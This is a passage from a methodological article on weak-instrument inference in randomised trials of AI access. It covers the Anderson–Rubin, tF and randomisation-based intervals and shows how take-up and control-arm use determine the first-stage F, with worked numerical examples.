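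The choice between the conventional and robust F hardly matters if the arms are the same size, but it can matter a great deal if they aren't. Suppose a trial offers access to 100 people, ten of whom use it, and has 300 controls, none of whom use it. The conventional formula pools the variance across the arms and gives an F of about 33. The robust formula lets the variance differ between the arms and gives 11. The robust figure is correct because all the uncertainty about take-up comes from the 100 people offered access. With 300 people offered access, 30 users and 100 controls, the conventional formula gives 11 and the robust one gives 33.

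When a trial assigns access by team or office, the first-stage standard error must also allow for similarity within each group. In teams of ten with a within-team correlation in use of 0.2, the variance of the take-up difference is 2.8 times what it would be if people were independent, so clustering reduces an F of 28 to 10. Lee and colleagues' cut-off stays valid with robust or clustered errors as long as the analyst uses the same type of variance estimate for the first stage and the IV estimate.

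Software may print the effective F and the Kleibergen–Paap statistic alongside the robust F. In a trial with a single offer as the instrument, all three are equal. Montiel Olea and Pflueger proposed the effective F in 2013 for settings with several instruments and unequal variances, where even the robust F can be a poor guide to bias. It rescales the first-stage statistic by an average of the robust variances across the instruments. With one instrument there is nothing to average, so it equals the robust F.

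### What happens when low-F results disappear

In the error rates above, a trial with an F below the cut-off counts as a failure to reject the null. In practice, a researcher with a low F may drop the result or try another specification, so readers see only the results that passed.

Suppose many teams run the same trial, with a population F of 4.8, and publish only if the observed F exceeds 10. About 11% of the trials pass, because chance has put more of the people inclined to use AI in the arm offered it. By the formula in the previous section, any trial that passes has a median error of at least 38% of the ordinary regression's bias. Across all the trials, the median error is at most 6% of that bias.

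Significance tests are also less reliable in the published trials. If ρ = 0.5, the t-test rejects a true hypothesis in less than 5% of all trials, but in about one in six published ones. If ρ = 1, it rejects the true hypothesis in every published trial.

Angrist and Kolesár credit Hall, Rudebusch and Wilcox (1996) with an early demonstration that screening on F can do more harm than good when instruments are truly weak. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Andrews, Stock and Sun for the finding that dropping specifications with a low F can cause severe distortion. Staiger and Stock had warned against an even weaker screen, which requires only that the first stage be statistically significant. In their example with ten instruments and a population F of 4, the first stage passes this screen more than 99% of the time, even though a quarter of the ordinary regression's bias remains.

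Keeping a result only if the first stage has the expected sign reduces median bias. Angrist and Kolesár prove that, among all rules requiring the first-stage t-statistic to exceed some cutoff, a cutoff of zero gives the smallest median bias. When the sign is wrong, the median error is larger than the bias of the ordinary regression, so even a few such samples can add substantially to the bias. This is why the screen can halve the median bias at a population F of 3.5, where only 5.6% of samples have the wrong sign. The screen barely changes the largest ρ that keeps false rejections below 10%, which goes from 0.76 to 0.75. Slightly stricter screens can increase bias. At a population F of 5, requiring a t-statistic above just 0.38 gives more bias than no screen.

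Sign-screening makes sense in trials of AI access because an offer should raise use. Under one-sided noncompliance, no controls use the system, so the first-stage estimate cannot be negative and screening changes nothing. Screening can matter when many controls use an equivalent system. In either case, a team that gets a low F should publish the result with the F beside it and use a test that remains valid at that F.

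### How published papers fare

The 61 papers in which Lee and colleagues examined ρ also show how economists handle single-instrument results. They come from the 757 articles, excluding comments and proceedings, that the *American Economic Review* published between 2013 and 2019. Of those articles, 123 used IV. The 61 papers contained 1,311 specifications, each a distinct combination of outcome, treatment, instrument and controls. Lee and colleagues weighted the specifications so that each paper counted equally, and could obtain a first-stage F for 847 of them.

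The quartiles of F were 14, 46 and 225. Most specifications therefore exceeded the threshold of 10, but at least a quarter were below 16.38 and more than half were below 104.7. About 60% had an F of at least 10 and a t-statistic above 1.96, so most readers would have accepted their results as significant.

When Lee and colleagues applied the tF correction to results of this kind, 24% were no longer significant at the 5% level. For a quarter of specifications with a known F, the correction lengthened the 95% confidence interval by at least 49%. A fixed cut-off would have eliminated more results. In the earlier draft, which covered 57 papers, requiring an F above 104.7 eliminated at least half of the apparently significant results.

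The correction allows for the worst possible ρ, so a result that fails it may come from a setting where ρ is small and the ordinary t-test was sound. The 24% is therefore not an estimate of how many findings are false. Lee and colleagues also gave equal weight to every specification within a paper, including placebo tests that the researchers expected to be insignificant, and they do not claim that any paper's conclusions are wrong.

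Fewer than 3% of the specifications came with an AR test or interval. About 30% came with the regression of the outcome on the instrument, which readers can use as the AR test of a zero effect.

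## Tests and intervals that stay valid with a weak instrument

The AR test and the tF procedure both keep their stated level however weak the instrument is. The AR test calculates its standard error at the hypothesised effect instead of the estimated one, while tF uses the usual standard error but requires a larger t-statistic. The two can give different results for the same trial.

### The Anderson–Rubin test

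The AR test needs each participant's assignment, use and outcome. It has four steps:

1. Choose a hypothesised effect of use, β₀.
2. Calculate Y − β₀D for every participant, which removes the hypothesised effect from the outcomes of people who used the system.
3. Compare the average of this adjusted outcome between the arms, with a standard error that allows for unequal variances and, if the trial assigned access by team, for clustering.
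4. Reject β₀ at the 5% level if the resulting t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value.

If c is the share of compliers, the offer raises the average outcome by c times the complier effect and the average of β₀D by c times β₀. The average adjusted outcome (the outcome minus β₀D) therefore differs between the arms by c × (complier effect − β₀). This difference is zero when β₀ is correct, however small c is and however much the effect varies between people. So the test requires only that the difference between the two arms' sample averages be roughly normally distributed.

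With β₀ = 0, the second step changes nothing and the test is the ordinary ITT test. The ITT p-value is therefore already a valid test of no effect of use, provided that the exclusion restriction holds. (*Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) develops a version that allows for direct effects of the instrument.)

The AR test is also the most powerful unbiased test when there is one instrument, according to a proof by Moreira that Angrist and Kolesár cite. An unbiased test is at least as likely to reject a false hypothesis as a true one.

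### From the test to an interval

The 95% AR interval contains every β₀ that the test does not reject. An analyst could try thousands of values, but there is a formula. With d for the ITT estimate and p for the difference in take-up, the interval contains every β that satisfies

(d − βp)² ≤ 3.84 × [SE(d)² − 2β × Cov + β² × SE(p)²]

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. This is a quadratic inequality in β, so its two roots are the ends of the interval. Kang, Peck and Keele (2016), in *Inference for Instrumental Variables*, derive it from the random assignment alone and note that Fieller had published the same equation in 1954. The interval always contains the IV estimate, but it is usually not centred on it.

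The interval is bounded only if the coefficient of β², which is p² − 3.84 × SE(p)², is positive, and this requires a first-stage F above 3.84. When the hypothesised effect β is very large, the adjusted outcome Y − βD consists almost entirely of −βD, so comparing the arms on it amounts to comparing their take-up. If the difference in take-up is not significant at the 5% level, the test cannot reject that effect or any larger one.

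An unbounded interval means that the data are compatible with the offer having had no effect on use, in which case the offer provides no information about the effect of use. Kang and colleagues describe this as a deliberate feature of the method and advise researchers to report the interval even if they add a narrower one based on prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Dufour that any interval with correct coverage at every instrument strength must sometimes be infinite. The usual interval is always finite, so it cannot have correct coverage at every instrument strength.

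An unbounded AR set can exclude some effects. Suppose 150 people are offered access, three of them use it, no control does, and the ITT t-statistic is 2.5. The first-stage F is 3.1. If ρ is zero at a hypothesised effect of zero, the AR set contains every effect above 2.7 SD and every effect below −116 SD. It excludes zero because the ITT effect is significant, but it puts no upper limit on the benefit. The IV estimate is 14 SD because the three users would have to account for the whole 0.29 SD difference between the arms. Chance or a violation of the exclusion restriction is a more plausible explanation.

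### The tF correction

The tF procedure was designed for readers who have only the IV estimate, its standard error and the first-stage F, as is often the case with a published trial. The reader looks up a multiplier for the observed F, multiplies the reported standard error by it, then uses 1.96 as usual. Comparing the original t-statistic with a correspondingly higher critical value is equivalent. As with the F cut-offs, the F and the standard error must come from the same type of variance estimate.

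| First-stage F | tF critical value | tF multiplier | AR multiplier, estimated ρ = 0 | AR multiplier, estimated ρ = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.66 | 9.52 | 5.02 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 6.86 | 3.50 | 2.08 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| 16 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 25 | 2.45 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2.14 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 104.7 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The tF columns come from Lee and colleagues' table, with interpolation between its entries. The AR columns use Angrist and Kolesár's formula for the length of the AR interval relative to the usual one. The estimated ρ in those columns is the endogeneity calculated at the IV estimate, not at a hypothesised effect of zero.

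Lee and colleagues built the tF curve from the same worst case as the cut-off of 104.7. For each true instrument strength, they found the range of first-stage results that lead to no rejection. They chose the curve so that, when the instrument is weak, the first-stage result falls in this range with a probability of exactly 95%. They checked numerically that the test never rejects more than 5% of the time at other values of ρ.

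The multipliers apply only to 5% tests and 95% intervals. A 1% test needs a separate table and is much stricter. Its critical value is about 8.9 at an F of 10, and even above an F of 252 it is 2.73 instead of the usual 2.58. At the 5% level, tF, like AR, gives no finite interval if F is 3.84 or below. But the tF interval is then always the whole line, so the evidence against a zero effect in the example with three users would be lost.

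The main weakness of tF is that it does not use the information in the data about ρ. It increases the standard error by the same 75% in every trial with an F of 10, whether selection into use is strong or absent.

### Using the estimated endogeneity

Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2023), in *What to do when you can't use '1.96' Confidence Intervals for IV*, remove much of this conservatism with VtF, a procedure whose critical value depends on both F and the estimated ρ. For a test, the analyst calculates ρ at the hypothesised effect. For an interval, the analyst calculates ρ at the IV estimate and looks up separate multipliers for the lower and upper ends. The only extra input is the standard error of the ITT effect, which the analyst can use to calculate ρ.

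VtF also gives a simple rule for when the usual interval is valid. If F exceeds 10 + 100 × |ρ|, with ρ calculated at the IV estimate, the usual interval contains the entire VtF interval and so has at least 95% coverage. The threshold for F is 30 when ρ is 0.2 and 100 when ρ is 0.9.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 89 specifications from ten studies in leading economics journals, all with an F between 3.84 and 104.7. The VtF interval was shorter than both the AR and tF intervals in every specification. They also show that the VtF interval can never be more than 8.8% longer than the AR interval, whereas the AR interval can be longer than the VtF interval by any amount.

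Those gains are real, but a second comparison is harder to interpret. It covered specifications with an F below 18 in which the usual test of a zero effect was valid. In 13 of them, the effect was not significant under the usual test, AR or tF. VtF rejected a zero effect in about 22% of these 13, weighting each study equally. In a trial, that would mean reporting a significant effect of use when the offer had no significant effect. VtF still keeps its 5% level because it rejects less often in other samples. But Angrist and Kolesár find it hard to imagine a convincing case for a significant IV estimate without a significant ITT effect. Their objection is persuasive for a trial meant to establish whether the system has any effect, since the ITT comparison tests exactly that under the exclusion restriction.

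The same conflict can arise with tF. If the ITT t-statistic is 1.9, F is 10 and ρ is 0.95, the IV t-statistic is about 4.1. This exceeds the tF critical value of 3.43, so tF rejects even though the ITT effect falls just short of significance. Each test is valid if the researcher chooses it in advance. Running them all and reporting whichever rejects is invalid, as is using the ordinary interval when F is high and AR when it is low, a practice Lee and colleagues warn about.

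### Which interval is shorter

At an F of 16, a tF interval is 42% longer than the usual interval and an AR interval is 15–32% longer, depending on the estimated ρ. At an F of 25, the tF interval is 25% longer and the AR interval is 9–18% longer. The AR interval is shorter than the tF interval in both cases because it uses the estimated covariance instead of the worst case.

Lee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, among samples in which both intervals are finite, the expected length of the AR interval is infinite and that of the tF interval is finite. In their simulation with a population F of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the average length of the tF intervals settled at about 3.55, while the average for AR was still jumping after 500,000 samples.

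Both results are correct, because one compares lengths at a given F and the other averages over all values of F above 3.84. Just above 3.84, the length of an AR interval is roughly proportional to 1/(F − 3.84), unless the estimated ρ is zero, while the length of a tF interval is roughly proportional to the square root of that quantity. AR intervals grow so fast as F approaches 3.84 that their average length is infinite, even though few samples have an F that close to 3.84. With a population F of 10, only about 1% of trials have an observed F between 3.84 and 4. Another 15% have an F below 3.84, where neither method gives a finite interval.

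An average over trials whose F came out at 3.9 is not relevant to a researcher who already has an F of 16. By the formulas behind the table, the AR interval is always shorter than the tF interval when F is between about 7 and 55. Below 7, which one is shorter depends on the estimated ρ. Above about 84, the tF interval is always shorter, but both are within 5% of the usual interval's length.

Whether either correction is worth the extra interval length depends on ρ. If ρ is usually as small as Angrist and Kolesár believe, the longer intervals improve coverage little. In a simulation by Kang and colleagues with 100 participants and 10% take-up, the median AR interval was three times as long as the usual one, and 26% of the AR intervals were infinite. Yet the usual interval covered the true effect 94% of the time even at 5% take-up. Its coverage fell badly only at 1.9% take-up, where it was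 below 50%. At that take-up, more than a third of trials with about 50 people offered access would have no users, and therefore no IV estimate.

### The trial with 150 people per arm, completed

The invented trial had an ITT effect of 0.25 SD with a standard error of 0.115, take-up of 10% in the offered arm and none in the control arm, and an F of 16.7. If users in the offered arm scored 0.94 SD higher than non-users, ρ is 0.2 at a hypothesised effect of zero. The IV estimate is then still 2.5 SD, and its usual standard error is 1.19.

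| Procedure | Statistic and critical value | Rejects a zero effect? | 95% interval (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual t-test | 2.09 against 1.96 | Yes | 0.16 to 4.84 |
| tF | 2.09 against 2.76 | No | −0.79 to 5.79 |
| AR | 2.17 against 1.96 | Yes | 0.26 to 5.67 |

The AR interval is finite because the quadratic's coefficient on β² is positive (0.01 − 3.84 × 0.0006 = 0.0077). It is 16% longer than the usual interval, and the tF interval is 41% longer than the usual one. Most of the AR interval's extra length is at the upper end, because a chance excess of willing users in the offered arm could have inflated the measured take-up, in which case the true effect per user is larger than 2.5 SD.

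A reader who applied tF to the published estimate might conclude that the finding was spurious. This would be a mistake. The ITT test has a p-value of 0.03 and is valid however weak the instrument is. tF fails to reject because it guards against a ρ of 1, and in these data a zero effect implies a ρ of only 0.2. When a trial has a significant ITT effect, failing tF does not overturn it. (A p-value of 0.03 from a single trial is still modest evidence, for reasons unrelated to instruments.)

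The usual t-test of a zero effect is also sound here, because the test does not over-reject for hypothesised effects that imply a ρ within ±0.565. In this trial, those are effects between −2.2 and 4.1 SD. Zero is well inside that range, but the upper part of the usual interval is outside it. At the IV estimate, ρ is −0.32. If AI adds 2.5 SD, the users would have scored 1.56 SD below the non-users without AI. The VtF rule would then require an F of 42 to justify the usual interval, but the F in this trial is 16.7.

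The size of the effect is much less certain than its sign. An AR interval from 0.26 to 5.67 SD includes both effects typical of ordinary educational interventions and implausibly large ones. Reporting "a significant gain of 2.5 SD" would be defensible as a claim about significance, but the 2.5 would be almost useless as an estimate of the effect's size.

### When only a handful of people use the system

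All of these procedures rely on a normal approximation. The number of users hardly affects its accuracy in a test of no effect, which compares the scores of 300 people, but matters a great deal when the hypothesised effect is large. At β₀ = 5, the adjusted outcome is Y − 5 for the 15 users and Y for everyone else, so those 15 dominate the comparison. The upper end of the AR interval in the example is therefore less trustworthy than the lower end.

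The normal approximation gets worse with fewer users. Suppose only five of the 150 people offered access use the system. The F is 5.2, so by the approximation the first stage is significant and the AR interval is finite. But if five users were assigned to the two arms at random, all five would be in the same arm about 6% of the time, so an exact test of the first stage would not reject at the 5% level.

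Randomisation inference replaces the normal curve with the trial's own lottery. Imbens describes the approach that Rosenbaum developed in 1996 and that Imbens and Rosenbaum extended in 2005. It starts like the AR test:

1. Choose β₀ and calculate Y − β₀D for everyone.
2. Calculate the difference between the arms.
3. Keep the adjusted outcomes fixed, redraw the assignment by the same procedure that the trial used, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this thousands of times.
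4. Reject β₀ if fewer than 5% of the redrawn differences are at least as large as the real one.

If use changes everyone's outcome by exactly β₀, the adjusted outcome is what each person would have achieved without the system, and the assignment cannot have affected it. The redrawn assignments then give the exact distribution of the difference, however many participants or users there are. The confidence set again contains every β₀ that the test does not reject.

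The weak point is the assumption that the effect is the same for everybody, which Imbens calls arguably restrictive and which is surely false for AI systems. A test of zero effect avoids some of this difficulty, since "no effect on anyone" is a meaningful hypothesis, but an interval for the complier effect does not.

Aronow, Chang and Lopatto (2024), in *Randomization-based confidence sets for the local average treatment effect*, largely solve this problem by dividing the difference by its standard error and recalculating both in every redraw. The test is still exact when the effect is constant. When effects vary, it becomes valid for the complier effect as the sample grows, however weak the instrument is, but it is not guaranteed to be exact in a small trial.

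Aronow and colleagues simulated a trial of 100 people, half of them assigned to treatment, with a true complier effect of zero. The usual 95% interval covered the true effect 73% of the time when 5% of people were compliers, 84% when 10% were, and 90% when 20% were. The randomisation-based sets covered it 95% of the time in all three cases. However, the simulation made a person's type determine almost all of the outcome, so ρ was close to −1. The 73% coverage resulted from a weak instrument combined with extreme selection, and the usual interval will have better coverage in most trials.

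Computation is no longer much of an obstacle. With 1,000 redraws, Aronow and colleagues' faster algorithm took about nine seconds for each simulated dataset. With the 10,000 they recommend for published results, it took about an hour.

Even when take-up is high, the approximate AR interval can differ from the exact interval in a small sample. Kang and colleagues re-analysed a job-training programme at four sites, with employment as the outcome. At a site with 169 participants and 79% take-up, the exact interval ran from −0.06 to 0.29 and the approximate AR interval from −0.07 to 0.19. At a site with 719 participants, the two intervals were nearly identical. Kang and colleagues recommend exact methods for small samples, which seems right for uplift trials too, since many have fewer than 169 participants.

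In large trials, the choice of method makes little difference even if take-up is low. Both papers re-analysed six experiments in which canvassers went door to door urging people to vote, with samples of about 1,300 to 5,000. Many residents were not at home, and in Columbus the canvassers reached only 14% of the people they were supposed to visit. The usual, AR and randomisation-based intervals agreed to within about 0.01 in every city.

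### Clustered assignment and covariates

Trials in companies often assign access by team, and analysts usually want to adjust for past performance. The AR test can accommodate both. To adjust for past performance or other covariates, the analyst adds them to the regression of Y − β₀D on assignment. To allow for clustering by team, the analyst sums each team's contributions to the difference between the arms before estimating the variance of that difference.

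Meng (2026), in *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, extends this to adjustment by machine learning. The analyst splits the teams into groups, trains models on all but one group to predict outcomes and use from the covariates, and applies those models to the group left out. The analyst then subtracts the predictions from Y and D and runs a clustered AR test on the remainders, which are the parts the covariates do not explain. Keeping teams whole ensures that no model trains on the colleagues of the people whose results it predicts. The method also needs the expected value of the assignment, which researchers already know in a randomised trial.

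Meng proves that the test keeps its level at any instrument strength as the number of clusters grows, provided the models predict well enough. In simulations with clustered data, the 95% sets covered the true effect about 95% of the time, compared with 51% and 69% when the analysis ignored the clustering. In deliberately difficult settings, coverage fell to 92%, and to 91% when the instrument was weak and had itself been estimated. A trial that randomises access does not need to estimate its instrument. Ignoring clusters evidently causes far more error than the machine learning does. The proof does not cover a trial with eight large teams, for which Meng points to Wang and Zhang's bootstrap version of the AR test.

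Flexible models may add little in a well-run experiment. Meng used three learning methods to re-analyse the Oregon health insurance lottery, where the first-stage F was about 2,000. The endpoints of the AR intervals differed by at most 0.01 across the methods.

Adjusting for even one covariate can change whether an estimate is statistically significant. When Aronow and colleagues adjusted the canvassing results for whether people had voted in the previous election, the interval for Detroit changed from [−0.009, 0.176] to [0.003, 0.153], making the estimate significant. In St. Paul it changed from [0.016, 0.284] to [−0.025, 0.231], and the estimate was no longer significant. Both adjustments are legitimate, so researchers should choose their covariates before they see the outcomes.

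### What a trial report should print

Few papers print enough for a reader to run these tests. Lee and colleagues examined five leading economics journals for 2021 and found 69 articles with at least one single-instrument analysis. Only 14 reported the estimates and standard errors for the ITT effect, the first stage and the IV regression. A trial of AI access needs only a few lines to do so:

- the ITT effect, with its standard error and p-value
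- take-up in each arm, as counts as well as percentages, with the definition of use
- the first-stage F, robust or clustered to match the design
- the IV estimate and its usual standard error
- the 95% AR interval, even if it is unbounded, or a randomisation-based interval if there are only a few users

A reader can use these numbers to recover the covariance, calculate ρ at any hypothesised effect, and apply tF or VtF. The entry for the invented trial would list an ITT effect of 0.25 SD (standard error 0.115, p = 0.03), use by 15 of the 150 offered access and 0 of the 150 controls, a robust F of 16.7, and an effect of use of 2.5 SD (standard error 1.19) with a 95% AR interval of 0.26 to 5.67.

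## How take-up and control-arm use set the strength of the instrument

Researchers can calculate the first-stage F from the number of people who used the AI system in each arm, without outcome data, and can predict it before the trial begins. Low take-up in the offered arm lowers F, but widespread use among controls can lower it much more.

### Calculating F from counts

Let p1 and p0 be take-up in the offered and control arms, and n1 and n0 the number of people in each arm. If use is a yes or a no, then

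F = (p1 − p0)² ÷ [p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

This is the robust F written in terms of counts, apart from any small-sample corrections the software applies. The formula assumes that the trial assigned individuals, not teams, and that one person's use does not influence another's. Replacing the observed take-up rates with expected ones gives the population F minus one.

If no control uses the system, the formula reduces to

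F = number of users in the offered arm ÷ share of that arm who are non-users

The invented trial with 15 users among 150 people has an F of 15 ÷ 0.9 = 16.7. If at most half of the offered arm uses the system, F is between one and two times the number of users, so ten users give an F of 10 to 20 and a hundred users give an F of 100 to 200. F does not depend on the size of the control arm, so extra controls make the ITT estimate more precise without strengthening the instrument.

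| People in the offered arm | 2% take-up | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 18 | 55 | 220 |
| 150 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 17 | 50 | 150 | 600 |
| 500 | 10 | 26 | 56 | 167 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 41 | 105 | 222 | 667 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The top row is for a trial with equal arms and 110 participants, the median trial size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. At that size, F exceeds 10 once take-up passes about 15%, and 104.7 once it passes about 66%.

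These figures are rough when there are few users. A trial that expects ten users will get fewer than ten about 46% of the time, and would need an expected count of about 16 to be 95% sure of getting at least ten. The normal approximation behind F is also poor at these numbers, as in the earlier example with five users.

### When controls use AI too

The table shows what happens as control-arm use rises in a trial with 500 people per arm, where 60% of the offered arm uses AI. The last column gives the sample size needed for the same power, relative to a trial with no control-arm use.

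| Control-arm use | Difference in take-up | F | Relative sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 points | 750 | 1 |
| 5% | 55 points | 526 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 40 points | 200 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 20 points | 42 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 | 36 |
| 55% | 5 points | 2.6 | 144 |

When take-up in the treatment arm is 60%, control-arm use of 50% cuts the difference in take-up from 60 points to 10. F depends on the square of that difference, so it falls to a thirty-sixth. It then halves because use now varies in both arms, which doubles the variance of the difference. At the same sample size, a 10-point difference gives an F of 10 when take-up is 60% and 50%, but 56 when it is 10% and zero. To reach an F of 104.7, a trial with take-up of 60% and 5% needs about 100 people per arm, and one with 60% and 50% needs about 5,100.

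When nearly everyone already uses AI, the instrument's strength depends on the few controls who do not. If everyone in the offered arm uses the system, F is the number of non-users among the controls divided by the share of controls who are users. With 500 people per arm and control-arm use of 95%, only 25 controls are non-users, so F cannot exceed about 26.

Some populations are already at that level. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates surveyed in December 2025 used AI in some way and 94% used it to help with assessed work. Only 38% said their institution provided AI tools, so a university that randomised a licence would mostly be offering students a substitute for something they already had. Use at work is less common. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of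 August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. In the technology industry, 44% used it daily.

Surveys like these are an imperfect guide to control-arm use, because they cover months of ordinary life, while a trial may last an hour. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes an experiment at a college where more than 80% of students had already adopted AI, yet almost no one in the group forbidden to use it did so during the experiment. Students had put their phones away, and two proctors in each lab recorded violations on a seating chart.

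Without a proctor, researchers may not know how many controls used AI. In the online experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an estimated 13% of controls did. There was direct evidence for 6% and a suspicious jump in word count for another 7%. But 31% of controls left the task page despite instructions to stay on it. Take-up in the offered arm was 84%, so the difference in AI use between the arms is 78 percentage points if only the 6% used AI and 53 points if everyone who left the page did. The IV estimate is 1.3 times the ITT effect in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. Even 31% may not be an upper limit, because controls could have used a chatbot on a phone without leaving the page.

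### Teams, subgroups and late follow-ups

When a trial assigns access by team or class, clustering divides F by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people per group and r is the within-group correlation in use. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 for the teams of ten in the earlier example and 5.8 for classes of 25, so a trial with such classes needs an apparent F of 58 for a real F of 10. The correlation could be substantial in workplaces, since Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week.

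If everyone in a group makes the same choice, r is one and F depends on the number of groups, not the number of people in them. This is nearly the case when an instructor decides for a whole class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial that assigned AI innovations to classes by term. Only two class-terms in the treatment group failed to comply, so the first stage was probably strong despite the clustering. Low take-up combined with large clusters is much more damaging, because ten users in one team strengthen the first stage little more than a single user does.

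The instrument is weaker within a subgroup because its F-statistic falls in proportion to the sample size. If a trial with an F of 40 divides its participants into four equal job grades with the same take-up, each grade has an F of about 10. Comparing the grades is harder still. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the sample needed to test an interaction at about four times that needed for a main effect.

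The instrument can also weaken over time. Many trials promise controls access at the end, which the guidelines recommend for ethical reciprocity. If take-up starts at 60% in the treatment arm and 5% among controls, but controls reach 55% by a six-month follow-up, F falls from 526 to 2.6. In the trial across 19 universities, every control-group professor adopted an AI innovation the following term. Its more general IV specification therefore separates current from earlier exposure and uses four instruments for the two treatments. Researchers can instead measure use as total months or hours, since people offered access early will still have used the system for longer. The estimate is then an effect per month, which is hard to interpret if most of the benefit comes in the first week. The simplest solution is to measure the main outcome before controls get access.

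An analyst can also give more weight to periods with a larger difference in take-up, as researchers did in trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

### What counts as use

The same trial can have a weak or a strong instrument depending on how the researchers define use. Suppose a trial with 500 people per arm finds an ITT effect of 0.15 SD, and that controls have access to AI of their own:

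| Definition of use | Offered arm | Control arm | F | IV estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI at least once | 95% | 90% | 9 | 3.0 SD |
| Used AI for at least half of tasks | 50% | 20% | 110 | 0.5 SD |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 45% | 25% | At least 46 | 0.75 SD for all tasks instead of none |

(The last F is a minimum because a share between 0 and 1 never varies more than a yes-or-no variable with the same average.)

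The ITT effect and its p-value are the same in every row, but the effect that researchers attribute to use changes. The definition in the top row badly violates the exclusion restriction, because the offer mainly led existing users to use AI more, and that increase doesn't change whether they count as users. The middle row has the same problem on a smaller scale. A person who goes from using AI on 10% of tasks to 40% still counts as a non-user, so any benefit to them inflates the estimate for heavier users. The bottom row is the most credible if each additional task done with AI helps about equally. Researchers should choose a definition before seeing the results, and a high F is not a reason to prefer one.

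*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) reports first-stage coefficients from 0.49 to 0.92, depending on the minimum length a conversation with the AI had to exceed to count as use. Dividing a given ITT effect by 0.49 instead of 0.92 nearly doubles the estimated effect of use. The researchers acknowledge that conversations shorter than ten minutes could affect participation in class, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

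The guidelines for AI evaluation trials suggest defining compliance operationally, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. This threshold may be useful for monitoring a trial, but it is a poor treatment variable for an IV estimate because it counts someone who used AI for three-quarters of their tasks as a non-user. The guidelines also recommend tracking partial compliance continuously, which avoids this problem.

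Even a continuous measure of use requires a decision about what counts as use. In *Generative AI in Action*, a customer service chat counts if the agent followed the assistant's suggestion fully or partly. The researchers note that access could also affect agents who do not use the suggestions. This could presumably happen if, for example, agents read the suggestions without following them.

Self-reports add error. In the experiment with college students, permission raised use by 61 points according to the students' own reports and by 66 points according to the logs of the accounts provided. The gap was larger for a sensitive activity, asking the AI to draft text, which 29% of students with access did according to the logs but only 17% reported. But logs of one tool don't capture use of others, as in the hospital trial.

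Even modest random error in reported use can severely weaken an instrument when take-up is low. In the invented trial with 150 people per arm, suppose a tenth of users deny using the system and a tenth of non-users report using it. Reported use is then 18% in the offered arm and 10% in the control arm. F falls from 16.7 to about 4, and the IV estimate rises by a quarter because the unchanged ITT effect is divided by a difference of 8 points instead of 10.

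### How many people a small difference requires

A small difference in take-up weakens the instrument and also shrinks the ITT effect, which is the complier effect multiplied by that difference. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, and an outcome with an SD of 1 in each arm, a trial needs roughly

people per arm = 15.7 ÷ (difference in take-up × complier effect)²

To detect a complier effect of 0.5 SD, a trial needs 63 people per arm if the difference in use between the arms is 100 percentage points, 250 if it is 50 points, 1,000 if it is 25 points and 6,300 if it is 10 points. Doyle notes in *Quick guide to power calculations* that a trial with 25% take-up must offer the treatment to 16 times as many people as one with full take-up, and treat four times as many.

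Putting this sample size into the formula for F gives a useful result:

F = 15.7 ÷ (complier effect² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)])

The square bracket can never exceed 0.5. Any trial with equal arms, individual assignment and 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 SD therefore has an expected F of at least 126, whatever its take-up and control-arm use. Conversely, a trial with an F of 10 has 80% power only if the complier effect is at least 1.8 SD. A weak instrument in a trial of AI access is thus nearly always a sign that the trial was too small to detect a plausible effect. (Clustering can break the link if use is much more similar within teams than outcomes are.)

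The accuracy of the sample-size calculation depends on the take-up forecast, and Doyle warns that forecasts are often too optimistic. A trial that expects 40% take-up and no control-arm use needs about 390 people per arm for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 SD. If only 10% use the system, power falls to about 11%, even though F is still 44, which most readers would consider respectable.

The inverse-square rule is slightly pessimistic when people can predict their own gains. David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* that the people who benefit most then take up the offer first, so the complier effect is larger when take-up is lower. In an example based on a financial education trial, reducing take-up from 100% to 50% lowered power from 99.7% to 64.7% without sorting, but only to 90.4% with perfect sorting. At 5%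 take-up, power was very low either way. People who would benefit most can also be less likely to take up the offer. Badly managed firms, for instance, may not know that they need help. Sorting affects power but not F, which depends only on who uses the system.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard than the calculation above, with a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD where no benchmark exists. At that significance level, a trial planned for an effect of 0.35 SD and a 50-percentage-point difference in take-up needs about 870 people per arm, almost 16 times as many as in the median trial discussed by Paskov and colleagues.

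### Raising take-up

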